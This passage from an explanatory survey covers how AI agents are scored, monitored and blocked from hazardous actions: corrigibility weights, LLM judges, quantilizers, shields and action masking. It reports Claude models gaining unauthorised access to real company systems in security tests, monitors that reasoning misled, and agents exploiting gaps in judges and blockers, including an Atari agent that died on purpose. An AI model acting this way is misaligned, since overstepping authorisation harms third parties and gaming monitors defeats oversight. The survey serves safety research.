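Barrington suggests that the permitted risk should depend on how much risk the agent has already taken. After the first act, the agent would have about 0.4% left, so the second would be forbidden. This raises the question of when the allowance resets. With a lifetime allowance of 1% and a risk of 0.001% per act, the agent has to stop after about a thousand acts. If the allowance resets after every run, the risk builds up across runs instead.

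Designers must also choose whether the cut-off applies to probability or to expected harm. Many writers since Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 have treated very small probabilities as zero. Barrington objects that, under the ban, a tiny chance of killing one person would then count the same as an equal chance of killing a billion. He proposes rounding the expected harm instead. If the agent rounds expected deaths to the nearest 0.02, a 0.6% chance of killing one person gives 0.006 expected deaths, which rounds to zero, so the agent may weigh the act's benefits in the ordinary way. The same chance of killing a billion people gives six million expected deaths, which does not round to zero.

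Rounding also helps when every option is dangerous. If one act has a 30% chance of killing someone and another has a 30.1% chance, both round to 0.30, so the agent can choose the second if it would cure billions of headaches. A rule that always demands the smallest risk would forbid the second act. Small differences in risk can still matter under rounding, because 30.9% rounds to 0.30 and 31.1% rounds to 0.32. Barrington accepts this because a rule that always let benefits justify a little more risk would no longer be a ban.

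In his most awkward case, Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber. One of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger kills Amber, but many other people die if he doesn't pull it. If an empty chamber is next, pulling the trigger only frightens her, and nobody else is in danger. If a 1% risk is permissible, Ronnie should pull the trigger, because that prevents many deaths on average. But if he knew the chamber was loaded, the ban would forbid pulling the trigger, and if he knew it was empty, he would have no reason to pull it.

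Barrington replies that we should expect this from a rule about acts as well as outcomes. Ronnie's uncertainty is small enough to permit the act but large enough to give him a reason for it. But by his own standards, Ronnie does better not to look into the chamber, because if he looks, he will never save anyone. This is troubling for AI, because an agent under the same rule could have a reason to avoid finding out how dangerous its actions are.

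Training such an agent means penalising the risk itself. Barrington describes a painkiller that cures a headache but has a 50% chance of killing the patient. An agent that prescribes it should lose points even if the patient recovers. The hazardous step in the sequence is the prescription, not the death. The score can reflect that hazard only if the record includes what the agent knew about the drug.

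### Putting safety first with large weights

A ban of this kind gives one consideration lexicographic priority over another, which means the second counts only when actions tie on the first, much as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only if their first letters match. This works badly if the first consideration is the exact probability of a violation, because two actions rarely have the same probability, so the second consideration almost never counts. Rounding the probabilities creates ties, as does using safety tests with only a few possible results.

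Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses several such tests for an assistant that should be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it or shut it down. In a single round, the assistant can act immediately and disable its off switch, ask for approval and wait, or shut itself down. It receives five scores:

| Score | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| U₁ | waiting for approval | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting or shutting down |
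| U₂ | keeping the off switch working | −1 to 0 |
| U₃ | telling the truth | 1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise |
| U₄ | avoiding large or irreversible effects | −1 to 0 |
| U₅ | usefulness for the task | −B to B |

The assistant maximises a weighted sum, with the largest weight α₁ on the first score and the smallest, α₅, on the last. The weights must also satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
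α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

where c is the smallest loss on U₄ that the assistant can incur, other than zero. These gaps ensure that no gain on a lower priority can make up for a failure on a higher one.

For example, if B is 1 and c is 0.5, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 meet all the conditions. An assistant that acts without approval then scores at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3, even if it is honest and does the task perfectly. Waiting is always better, because an assistant that waits scores at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, even if it lies, has the largest possible impact and fails at the task.

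The other gaps work the same way. An assistant that waits but lies scores at most 5, while one that waits and tells the truth scores at least 10. The truthful assistant scores at most 14.5 if it has any measured impact, and between 15 and 17 if it has none. A threshold of 15 therefore accepts exactly the rounds in which the assistant passes every safety test.

Nayebi proves that with such gaps, every optimal policy for a single round waits, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and minimises its impact, and then does the task as well as it can within those limits. The proof requires the usefulness score to be bounded, since otherwise a big enough benefit could outweigh any fixed weight. Finer measurement also requires a larger weight. If c is 0.01 instead of 0.5, α₄ must exceed 200.

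A second theorem allows for mistakes in the learned scores and in the assistant's planning. The chance of a safety failure is at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × scoring error)

where each Δ is the margin by which the weights meet one of the conditions. In the example, the margins are 1, 5 and 0.5, so if both errors are 0.002, the chance of failure is at most 3.2%. Multiplying all the weights by ten does not help, because errors in the five scores then count ten times as much too. The scoring error is also the largest error on any possible history, which is a much stronger requirement than a low average error. A learned scorer that is nearly always accurate but badly wrong about one rare history does not meet it.

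For many rounds, the guarantee is much weaker. Failing a test now could, in principle, lead to higher scores in every later round, so the margins must exceed the most that later rounds could contribute:

2γ/(1 − γ) × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅)

With the weights above and γ at 0.9, this is 522, while the largest margin is 5. Raising α₁ increases the margin, but it also increases the rewards possible in later rounds. Nayebi notes that raising α₁ helps only if γ is below 0.5, and suggests limiting the rewards when γ is larger. The limit would have to be stricter for later rounds, because using the same limit in every round would also shrink the margins.

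The theorem's conditions are even stricter, because all three margins must be large enough. The margin for impact is at most α₄, while the weights in the brackets always add up to more than 4.5 times α₄. No choice of weights works unless γ is below 0.1, which means a point in the next round is worth less than a tenth of a point now. Thomas and colleagues' robots used a γ of 0.99.

Even then, the bound on the chance of failure contains a factor that grows more than tenfold with each round. After ten rounds this factor exceeds a billion, so the errors would have to be extremely small for the bound to be informative.

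A designer who only wants to certify finished runs can avoid this problem by scoring each run by its worst round and keeping the threshold at 15.

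## Dangerous sequences that still score above the threshold

A penalty for a hazardous step, however large, has no effect if the scoring program doesn't detect the step. The program may miss it because the record omits what made the step dangerous, or because a scoring rule learned from examples scores the record incorrectly. Searching for high-scoring runs makes both kinds of error matter more, because the search also finds runs that score well only because of these errors.

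### Hazards that the record leaves out

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The prompts set out a fictional exercise and stated that the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. The same actions would have harmed nobody in an isolated simulation, so a scoring program that relied on the prompt's description would have passed them as part of the exercise.

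The prompts also did not specify which systems belonged to the exercise. In one incident, the model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic reran parts of that test with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Whether an action is authorised depends on what people have agreed, which a list of commands and results does not show unless someone adds it.

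Missing facts only partly explain what happened. The records contained considerable evidence that the systems were real, and Anthropic concluded that the models tended to disregard or misread it. In July, the company had reported that the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It based this on their written reasoning, which kept describing one, but by September it considered the claim too strong. In the most serious incident, the model barely changed its behavior when the evidence was made clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

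Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. These monitors would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's reasoning led them to wrongly treat the environment as simulated. Adding more to the record can therefore make a score less accurate. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a language model judge that reads the request, the visible interactions, the inputs to each tool and a description of the task's risks, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Where a program can check for a violation directly, for instance by inspecting changes to the environment, the study uses the program instead.

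Written reasoning can also be a poor record of how an agent reached its decisions. Under process-based supervision, people check the steps an AI system writes down instead of only its results. But each written step is the outcome of a process nobody has seen. If the system thinks for five hours and then proposes sending an email, the record contains the proposal but may omit its purpose.

One version of process-based supervision does not require the written steps to match the hidden thinking. The system has no contact with the outside world while it thinks, and auditors rate some of its proposals before anyone acts on them. Training then works much as in MONA, but this still doesn't show the auditors what the email is for.

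Even a complete list of actions may not reveal a hazard if nobody knows which combinations are dangerous. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, points out that designers can remove obviously dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, from an agent's options. Each remaining action is harmless in normal circumstances, and short combinations probably are too. But nobody can be sure that thousands or millions of actions are safe together when a capable agent has chosen them for their combined effect. Nobody can fully observe the state of the outside world either, or list the features that would signal a coming catastrophe.

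Osogami therefore proposes limiting how long agents may act without supervision. Once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk, an agent may take T actions in a row before it has to consult a person. Steps with no outside effect, such as internal reasoning, need not count toward T.

This can go wrong with the valves. If no single setting does any harm by itself, every one-action sequence is safe, but half the two-action sequences are hazardous. Osogami assumes that one more action adds little risk, and presents the limit as a baseline for further research.

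Splitting a hazard between agents can also hide it. If one agent opens the feed and another shuts the vent in a separate run, neither record contains a mismatch. Osogami suggests assessing agents that work together as a single network of actions, but has no solution for agents whose actions combine by chance.

### Learning a score from labelled runs

Designers who cannot define a hazardous run may still recognise one when they see it. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, train a neural network on runs that each have a single label, safe or unsafe, with no indication of which step was at fault. After each step, the network estimates the probability that the run so far is safe. The score of a step is the new estimate divided by the previous one:

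score of step t = P(safe up to step t) / P(safe up to step t − 1)

For the agent clearing space on a server, the estimates might look like this:

| Step | Estimated probability that the run is safe | Score of the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the largest files | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2. Compress old logs | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 3. Delete the only copy of the accounts | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4. Clear the cache | 0.05 | 1 |
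| 5. Write a summary | 0.05 | 1 |

The final estimate is the product of the five scores, because everything else cancels out. Low and Kumar assume that no score exceeds 1, so the estimate can never rise. The chores after the deletion therefore cannot make up for it, although they did when the score was a sum.

The network also keeps a compact numerical summary of the run so far, which the agent receives as part of its state. The summary serves the same purpose as the current node in a reward machine, but the network learns what to store from the labels.

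The agent then learns to maximise reward while keeping the expected share of safe runs at or above a target. Low and Kumar set the target at 0.9, because a target of 1 would make the agent very conservative. Standard training methods work with sums, so they take logarithms:

E[sum of log(score of step t)] ≥ log 0.9

If the estimates are right, this is at least as strict as the original target, because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. But Low and Kumar also discount the later terms, which loosens the requirement again. Suppose γ is 0.99 and, 300 steps into a run, the agent takes a step that scores 0.3, meaning that it cuts the probability of safety by 70%. After discounting, the step counts as if it had scored 0.94. The agent could take such a step in every run and still meet the target.

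Low and Kumar tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks in which a run was unsafe if it had more than 25 unsafe steps. The labels came from a script, and the network was about 95% accurate before the agent started learning. On every task, the trained agents averaged fewer than 25 unsafe steps per run. Their rewards were generally close to those of an agent given the rule from the start, but were roughly a fifth lower for two simulated robots.

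Many runs can be unsafe despite these averages. For a simulated walking robot, the average was 24.1 unsafe steps. Low and Kumar trained eight agents for each task, and the standard deviation among the eight averages was 3.9, so some agents probably averaged more than 25.

The network assigned most of the blame to steps at or just after the point where a run passed 25 unsafe steps, and little to stretches with no unsafe steps. This is sensible because the labels change only at that point, but each of the first 25 unsafe steps contributed as much to the total as the 26th. For the valves, the same pattern would put the blame on the vent setting, because no run is hazardous until then.

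The method needs many labelled runs. It used between about 2,700 and 5,800 on eight of the tasks, which would be a lot of work for human reviewers. The network also has to keep learning alongside the agent, because the agent produces new kinds of runs as it changes, and the network may misjudge them.

### How accurately language models judge whole runs

For agents that use software tools, the judge is often a language model that reads the record of the run. In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested such judges on 1,000 artificial runs, 497 of them unsafe. They built safe and unsafe versions from the same outlines, and in some runs a danger planted early took effect only several turns later. People checked all the labels.

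The table gives results for four of the judges. The share of safe runs that each rejected follows from the published figures.

| Judge | Unsafe runs passed | Safe runs rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | about 40% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.0% | about 18% | 76.4% |
| AgentDoG, a small model specialised in judging agents | 11.1% | about 61% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.5% | about 98% | 45.3% |

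Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate overall but passed more than twice as many unsafe runs as GPT-5.4. Llama 3.1 8B passed the fewest of the four because it rejected nearly everything. Some specialised safety models rejected too little. LlamaGuard3, for example, passed 96% of the unsafe runs.

GPT-5.4 accepted about 368 runs, of which about 64 (17%) were unsafe. Unsafe runs are probably much rarer in ordinary use. If only 1% of runs were unsafe and the judge's error rates stayed the same, about 0.2% of accepted runs would be unsafe, but the judge would still reject 40% of safe runs. Li and colleagues tested models available in early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

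*LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that carry out long tasks on computers, reports much better results for its judge, the language model DeepSeek-R1. Two people independently labelled 216 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed on 210 runs, and the judge matched their label on 202 of those, or 96%. The comparison leaves out the six runs the two people disagreed on, which may have been among the hardest. The 96% figure also does not show how many of the eight mismatches were unsafe runs that the judge passed.

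The two benchmarks use different runs, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but part of the gap probably comes from the judging instructions. The judge in *LPS-Bench* receives specific criteria for each case. Somebody has to know what might go wrong to write these criteria, so the 96% is mainly evidence about hazards that designers have anticipated.

A judge may also be unable to reach a verdict. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* leaves a run out of its calculations if a judgement remains unresolved and nobody has identified a violation. That makes sense when measuring how often agents misbehave, but such runs would have to fail a threshold meant for certification.

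### How selection multiplies rare mistakes

Suppose a far better judge passes only one in 1,000 hazardous runs, and only 1% of the candidate runs are hazardous. The share of accepted runs that are hazardous still depends on how often safe runs pass, which might be half the time on an easy task and one time in a million on a very hard one.

| Out of 100 million candidates | Easy task | Hard task |
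|---|---|---|
| Hazardous runs that pass | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Safe runs that pass | 49,500,000 | 99 |
| Hazardous share of accepted runs | 0.002% | 91% |

The judge catches 99.9% of hazardous runs in both cases. But on the hard task, real successes are so rare that most runs that appear to succeed are hazardous ones the judge missed.

In general, let h be the hazardous share of candidates, f the fraction of hazardous candidates that pass, and s the fraction of safe candidates that pass. The ratio of hazardous to safe runs among those accepted is

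h/(1 − h) × f/s

Selection makes hazardous runs rarer on the easy task, where f/s is 1/500, but far more common on the hard task, where f/s is 1,000. Raising the threshold θ may increase the hazardous share, because it can lower s while hardly lowering f if the hazardous runs that pass do so by a wide margin.

This calculation holds even if the agent is not trying to deceive the judge. A program that generated runs at random and kept the ones that passed would produce the same result. The result can be worse with an agent that learns from the scores, because it learns to produce more of whatever passes, including hazardous runs that the judge scores too high.

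Repeated attempts also help a hazardous plan to pass. GPT-5.4 passed 12.9% of the unsafe runs in *ATBench*. If an agent could submit five versions of a hazardous plan, and the judge's errors on them were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is

1 − 0.871⁵ ≈ 50%

In practice, a judge that catches one version will often catch similar ones, so random variations would probably succeed less often than this. An agent that learns from each rejection might succeed more often.

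*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) discusses the same risk for a "helper" model that oversees a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit the helper if training optimises for the helper's output or if the main system understands its own situation, and less likely if its goal is largely independent of that output. The risk also depends on how capable the main system is, including how much computing power it has for developing an exploit. A judge's measured error rate is therefore less likely to hold once training starts to reward passing that judge.

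### Quantilizers

Even with no information about the judge's errors, we can limit how much selection increases the risk. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(hazard | pass) = P(hazard and pass) / P(pass) ≤ P(hazard) / P(pass)

The inequality holds because the hazardous runs that pass are a subset of all hazardous runs. If one run in 10,000 is hazardous and 1% of runs pass, at most 1% of the passing runs are hazardous, even if the judge passes every hazardous run.

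For the easy task above, the bound is about 2%, but the true figure is 0.002%. For the hard task, only about one candidate in 91,000 passes, so the bound is far above 100% and useless.

A quantilizer is an agent designed around this bound. It starts with a base distribution, a source of plans that people already consider fairly safe, such as a model that imitates experienced operators. It ranks the plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, so the expected harm rises by a factor of at most 1/q. When q is 1, the agent follows the base distribution, and as q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser.

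An agent that draws plans from a base distribution until one passes a threshold is a quantilizer with q equal to P(pass). The base distribution bounds how often the agent picks hazardous plans only if the agent actually samples from it. An agent that searches for a passing plan by some other method may favour hazardous ones.

The bound is only useful if the base distribution is reasonably safe. For 100 valve cycles, coin tosses would be a useless base distribution because almost every run would contain a mismatch. Even a good base distribution limits what the agent can achieve. If one in a million of its runs is hazardous and the designer accepts a 1% risk, q can be as small as 1 in 10,000. The agent can then reliably produce only results that the base distribution would produce at least about once in 10,000 attempts.

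### Agents that aim for high evaluations

Alignment researchers disagree about whether to build agents whose goal is to find plans that an evaluator rates highly. Suppose an agent's goal is to find the maintenance plan that a safety inspector would rate highest. A plan that exploits a mistake in the inspector's judgement serves this goal as well as a safe plan does, or better if it earns a higher rating. If the agent's goal were a safe plant instead, exploiting the mistake would not help it.

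Opponents of this design doubt that anyone can build an evaluator that judges every possible plan correctly, because the number of plans grows exponentially with their length. A simpler task such as planting flowers has the same problem, because the agent is still optimising somebody's opinion of the flowers. The agent doesn't have to tamper with the evaluator for this problem to arise. Even if the evaluator were a mathematical function that existed only in the agent's calculations, the agent would still look for inputs that the function scores too highly.

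The objection applies to agents whose own goal is to get a high evaluation. An agent trained with evaluations as rewards might end up with some other goal, so the objection may not apply to it.

The opponents would rather build an agent that cares directly about the plant's safety. It would still compare plans, but only a few, and it would avoid any it expected to fool its own judgement. An agent that thought about its methods might also reject an exhaustive search, because it could foresee that the highest-scoring plan would probably exploit an error.

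Others reply that designers then have to give the agent exactly the right concern, and may get it slightly wrong. If training made an agent care about silent alarms instead of safe plants, it would use its full ability to keep the alarms silent, and disconnecting them would count as a success by its own standards. An agent that tries to avoid mistakes avoids what it considers mistakes, and its designers may not agree. Comparing three plans instead of billions helps only if the process that produced those three was safe.

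The defenders also argue that an evaluator only has to be good enough that the agent it evaluates cannot find its errors. Designers might achieve this by giving human evaluators AI assistance that improves along with the agent. The opponents answer that one badly overrated plan is enough to defeat an evaluator, whereas an agent with imperfect values can still behave well, just as people who love their families imperfectly can still treat them well. The defenders think this depends on how large the errors are in each case.

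Human experience partly supports the defenders. People who consider only a few options still fall for scams and join cults, so considering fewer plans does not guarantee good judgement. Grant-making organisations receive proposals written to impress them, and they respond by checking proposals more carefully rather than giving up on evaluation.

The selection arithmetic supports the opponents' warning when good plans are extremely rare, whatever the agent's goal. It doesn't show that every evaluator will fail, since almost no hazardous runs remained after selection on the easy task.

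Even the opponents accept that the agent has nothing to exploit if the evaluator approves only a few specific plans that people have listed. A table of valve scores in which every unlisted run fails is an evaluator of this kind. This exception no longer applies once designers want plans that they could not have written themselves.

### Handing control to a mentor

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that avoids unfamiliar actions without needing a list of hazards. Actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and potentially a lot to lose.

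At each step, the agent predicts its value, a discounted average of future rewards. If the highest value it can expect is −1 or lower, a mentor (a person or a trusted AI system) chooses the next action. A mentor also takes over at random times, less and less often but for longer stretches, so that the agent can learn from it. At all other times, the agent maximises its expected reward.

Suppose the agent gives probability p to the possibility that every reward from now on will be −L. Its value is then at most

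(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − p(L + 1)

This is −1 or lower when p is at least 2/(L + 1). If L is 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough to give a mentor control.

The agent assigns such probabilities because it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, with more weight on shorter programs. Suppose the valve controller has always matched the vent to the feed. One program describes the plant as the controller has observed it. A slightly longer program describes the same plant but adds a reward of −L at every step after the first mismatch. Both programs fit the past equally well, so no amount of experience without a mismatch can rule out the longer one. An action that would cause the first mismatch therefore has a low predicted value.

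Ebtekar and Cohen turn this into a safety theorem. Let K be the length, in bits, of the shortest program that can recognise a given event from the history and the agent's latest action. If

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

where C is a fixed constant, the agent will not cause the event while it is maximising reward unless a mentor has caused it first. Nobody has to list the event as a hazard or attach a penalty to it. It only has to be simple enough to describe, and the mentors must never cause it.

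A larger L also gives some protection after a mentor's mistake. If L is 1,000 times the minimum, the event must already have happened 36 times before the agent could cause it while maximising reward.

The drawback is that each extra bit in the event's description doubles the required L. If K + C is 100, L must exceed 10³⁰. A larger L also increases the number of times the agent may have to call on a mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps with a predicted value of −1 or lower is at most

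L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

where w is the weight that the agent initially gives to the true environment. With L at 999, γ at 0.99 and w at 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, this comes to about 69 million steps. The total stays finite however long the agent runs, so these steps eventually become a negligible share. With an L of 10³⁰, however, the bound is far too large to mean anything in practice. The true number could be much lower.

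A third theorem shows that, in the long run, the agent does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. Over the first T steps, the number of steps at which it falls noticeably short grows more slowly than T raised to any power above 2/3. For a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000, although the constants in the theorem could make the actual number of such steps much larger.

These results assume that the true environment is among those the agent considers, and that actual rewards are never negative. The safety theorem is useful only if the mentors are safe, which is harder to ensure than it sounds because a mentor may take over in a situation it would never have got into by itself.

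The agent is also impossible to build exactly as described, because no computer can do its calculations over all possible programs. Earlier work by Cohen and Marcus Hutter suggests a version that a computer could run, though very slowly. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks could approximate the method, and say experiments are needed to find out whether it can be both safe and useful on real tasks.

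The agent cannot distinguish good novelty from bad. Running the plant for a thousand cycles without a break is easy to describe and may be harmless, but with a large enough L, a mentor has to do it first. If a result requires skill that no mentor has, the agent may never achieve it.

The theorem also covers only events that the agent's own action completes. If the agent causes an explosion whose warning signs it has never learned to recognise, it calls on a mentor only after the explosion. The mentor can then take precautions, including shutting the agent down. But if the agent has already built another AI system without the same restrictions, the mentor may be unable to stop that system.

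## Blocking a dangerous step before it is taken

A score given after a run ends comes too late to stop a dangerous step in that run. Scoring whole sequences can still prevent harm if the agent submits a complete plan and acts only when the plan passes, or if designers train the agent on the scores of earlier runs.

Scoring a plan works if the agent can write down every step in advance and each step then has the expected result. Agents that use software tools often can't write down every step in advance, because later steps depend on what the tools return. An agent booking a business trip may have to look up the distance before it can tell whether company rules allow a flight. It could submit a plan with a branch for each possible result, but twenty lookups with two possible results each would produce more than a million branches.

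Training has a different weakness. An agent that learns by trial and error usually has to take a dangerous step, or one much like it, before it can learn from a low score to avoid that step.

### Penalties and blocking in three Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) compared a large penalty with blocking. They defined one catastrophe in each of three games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. A person watched a new agent play a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one before it took effect. The agent received a penalty for each attempt. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over from them.

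Other agents received the penalty, but nothing blocked their actions. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so no reward could offset a catastrophe. The Space Invaders comparison is weaker because the learning method there capped every reward and penalty at 1 point.

With blocking, the agents had no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell to 0.0001 per frame, from 0.005 without oversight. Agents that only received penalties had far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but never stopped causing them.

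In Pong, the agent probably kept attempting catastrophic actions because it forgot what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing such an action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts stopped when Saunders and colleagues switched off learning and made the agent always take its preferred action. The penalty formulas described earlier assume an agent that finds the best policy and keeps to it, which this agent did not do.

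The Blocker could also fail. In Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to earn. An early version of the Blocker did not detect the danger in the top right corner of the screen. After 16 million frames, an agent learned to wait there to be killed, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

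Human oversight also takes a lot of time. In Pong, the Blocker learned from 120 attempted catastrophes. About one observation in 166 was an attempt, and the person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, so the total was

0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 16,000 seconds, or about four and a half hours

Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, attempts became as rare as one in 100,000. Collecting 120 of them at that rate would have taken 110 days.

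Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that an agent can avert at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier. To prevent the loss, an overseer would have to recognise the mistake when the agent makes it.

### What a monitor can enforce

A program that applies a written rule can replace the human overseer if it can detect, from the steps so far, when the next one would break the rule. Whether this is possible depends on the kind of rule. *Defining liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) precisely defines two kinds, safety properties and liveness properties. A property here is the set of sequences that satisfy a rule. The sequences are infinite, but a run that ends can count as infinite if its last state repeats forever.

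A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens. Every violation shows up at an identifiable point, and nothing that follows can undo it:

if τ violates P, then for some n, every sequence that starts with the first n steps of τ violates P

Those first n steps are called a bad prefix. If the valves must match in every cycle, opening the feed and then shutting the vent is a bad prefix, even if the valves match in every later cycle.

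A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens. No finite sequence can rule it out:

every finite sequence has at least one continuation that satisfies P

"The plant eventually makes product" is a liveness property, because however long the plant has stood idle, it could still start tomorrow. A deadline turns it into a safety property. If the plant must make product within 100 cycles, 100 idle cycles are a bad prefix.

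Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a rule requiring that the valves always match and that the plant eventually makes product combines one of each.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that a monitor which watches a program and halts it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. When the monitor halts a run, it has seen only a finite beginning. Halting is justified only if the next step would complete a bad prefix, because otherwise the run might still have satisfied the property. A liveness property has no bad prefixes, so halting is never justified.

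Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise the result as two conditions. The sequence of actions must be enough to determine whether a run complies, and a compliant run must have nothing bad happen at any point. A limit on the average number of hazards fails the first condition, because it is impossible to tell from a single run whether the average is too high.

The second condition matters for scores because later rewards can bring a sum back above the threshold after a penalty. A monitor that halted every run whose running total fell below the threshold would therefore also halt runs that would have passed. A worst-step score never rises as the run continues, so the monitor can safely treat the first step below the threshold as a violation.

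A monitor may be unable to enforce even a safety property, because it can block only some events. For example, it can block a command to shut a valve but not a rise in pressure.

### The valve automaton as a blocker

The four-node automaton that rewarded matching valves can also block mismatched ones. The blocker tracks the automaton's current node during the run and rejects any setting that would lead to the node "failed".

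| Current node | Allowed settings | Blocked setting |
|---|---|---|
| ready | open, shut | none |
| feed open | open | shut |
| feed shut | shut | open |

Suppose the controller opens the feed and then tries to shut the vent. The blocker allows the feed setting, and the automaton moves to "feed open". The blocker then prevents the vent setting, so the automaton stays at "feed open" and the controller has to choose again. The only remaining choice is to open the vent, which completes the cycle safely.

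Simply halting the controller at "feed open" could be dangerous, because the vent might already be shut and pressure would build. The blocker therefore needs a safe action to replace the blocked one, as the human overseer had in the Atari games.

Sometimes no safe action is left. If the vent has jammed shut, every continuation from "feed open" is hazardous, so the blocker has to refuse to open the feed in the first place. It can find such positions by working backwards:

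1. Mark every position where a violation has already happened.
2. Mark every position from which each available action could lead to a marked position.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.

The blocker then prevents any action that could lead to a marked position. With the vent jammed shut, the procedure marks "failed" and then "feed open". The controller can still shut the feed and leave the plant idle.

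This method is very cautious because it blocks any step that could lead to danger, however unlikely. If the vent jams shut even once in a million cycles, the blocker never lets the controller open the feed. If the vent could jam in either position, both feed settings could lead to a mismatch, so the procedure marks "ready" as well, and no blocker can guarantee safety.

Researchers call a blocker derived this way a shield. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) describes the calculation as a game between the agent and its environment, which the agent wins if it never enters an unsafe state. The shield keeps the agent in positions from which it can always win. Building a shield requires a model of the environment and an automaton, possibly very large, for the safety formula.

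### Rules about the past

Varricchione and colleagues propose a simpler method. For each action, the designer writes a condition on the history so far, and the agent can choose the action only if its condition is true. Researchers call this action masking because it hides forbidden actions from the agent. The conditions use temporal logic with operators that look backwards, such as "in the previous step" and "since". For the valves, two conditions are enough:

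open the vent: allowed if the controller opened the feed in the previous step
shut the vent: allowed if the controller shut the feed in the previous step

To evaluate a condition, the mask needs only the current facts and whether each part of the condition was true one step earlier, rather than the whole history. The memory needed therefore depends on the length of the conditions, not the length of the run.

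The main theorem shows that if at least one action is always allowed, an agent can learn a policy that earns as much as any policy that obeys the mask. Ordinary reinforcement learning is enough if the agent's state includes the mask's stored truth values. A second theorem shows that for every shield there is a mask that blocks the same actions, if the mask has the same information.

But the designer has to find the dead ends by hand. Varricchione and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre hot water tank that must never become empty or full. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and up to 2 litres per second flow in while the inlet valve is open. To avoid wearing out the valve, the agent must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Three seconds of filling can add 6 litres, so the mask allows the agent to open the valve only at 93 litres or below. Three seconds with the valve closed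 can drain 3 litres, so the agent may close it only at 4 litres or above.

These conditions work if the agent can also leave the valve alone. If it had to choose "open" or "close" every second, it could open the valve at 93 litres and have 95 litres a second later. The level condition would then forbid "open", and the three-second rule would forbid "close". The theorem assumes that the designer has avoided such situations.

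In one experiment, a simulated robot served drinks and snacks to four party guests. It was not allowed to serve alcohol to children or give anyone a second drink or snack, but it could neither recognise children nor remember whom it had served. The mask had that information. The researchers compared the mask with an earlier method that rewards the robot for obeying the rules but blocks nothing. In ten training runs of 4,000 episodes each, the robot without the mask committed a median of 164.5 violations. The masked robot could not break the rules, and it learned to complete all the deliveries sooner.

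In another experiment, an agent had to sail laps around a small track. It lost 1 point per move and gained 3 for reaching any of four checkpoints from the correct direction. Without a mask, it learned to go back and forth over a single checkpoint. The mask allowed only moves that led onwards from the last checkpoint visited, and with it the agent learned to sail proper laps. The reward was the same in both cases, so the mask made up for its bad design.

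### Checking tool calls against formal rules

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, apply similar rules to language-model agents. Their system, Agent-C, provides five basic kinds of rule:

| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Before | a call is allowed only if a certain other call came earlier |
| After | a call must be followed by a certain other call |
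| Seq | two calls must occur in a certain order |
| Forall | every call to a tool must meet a condition |
| Exists | at least one call must meet a condition |

Rules can also refer to the results of earlier calls and to the tools' own data. In an online shop, for example, a rule can allow an agent to look up an order only if the agent has already successfully identified the customer by email and the order belongs to that customer. The last condition requires a query to the shop's database, because the record of calls may not show who owns the order.

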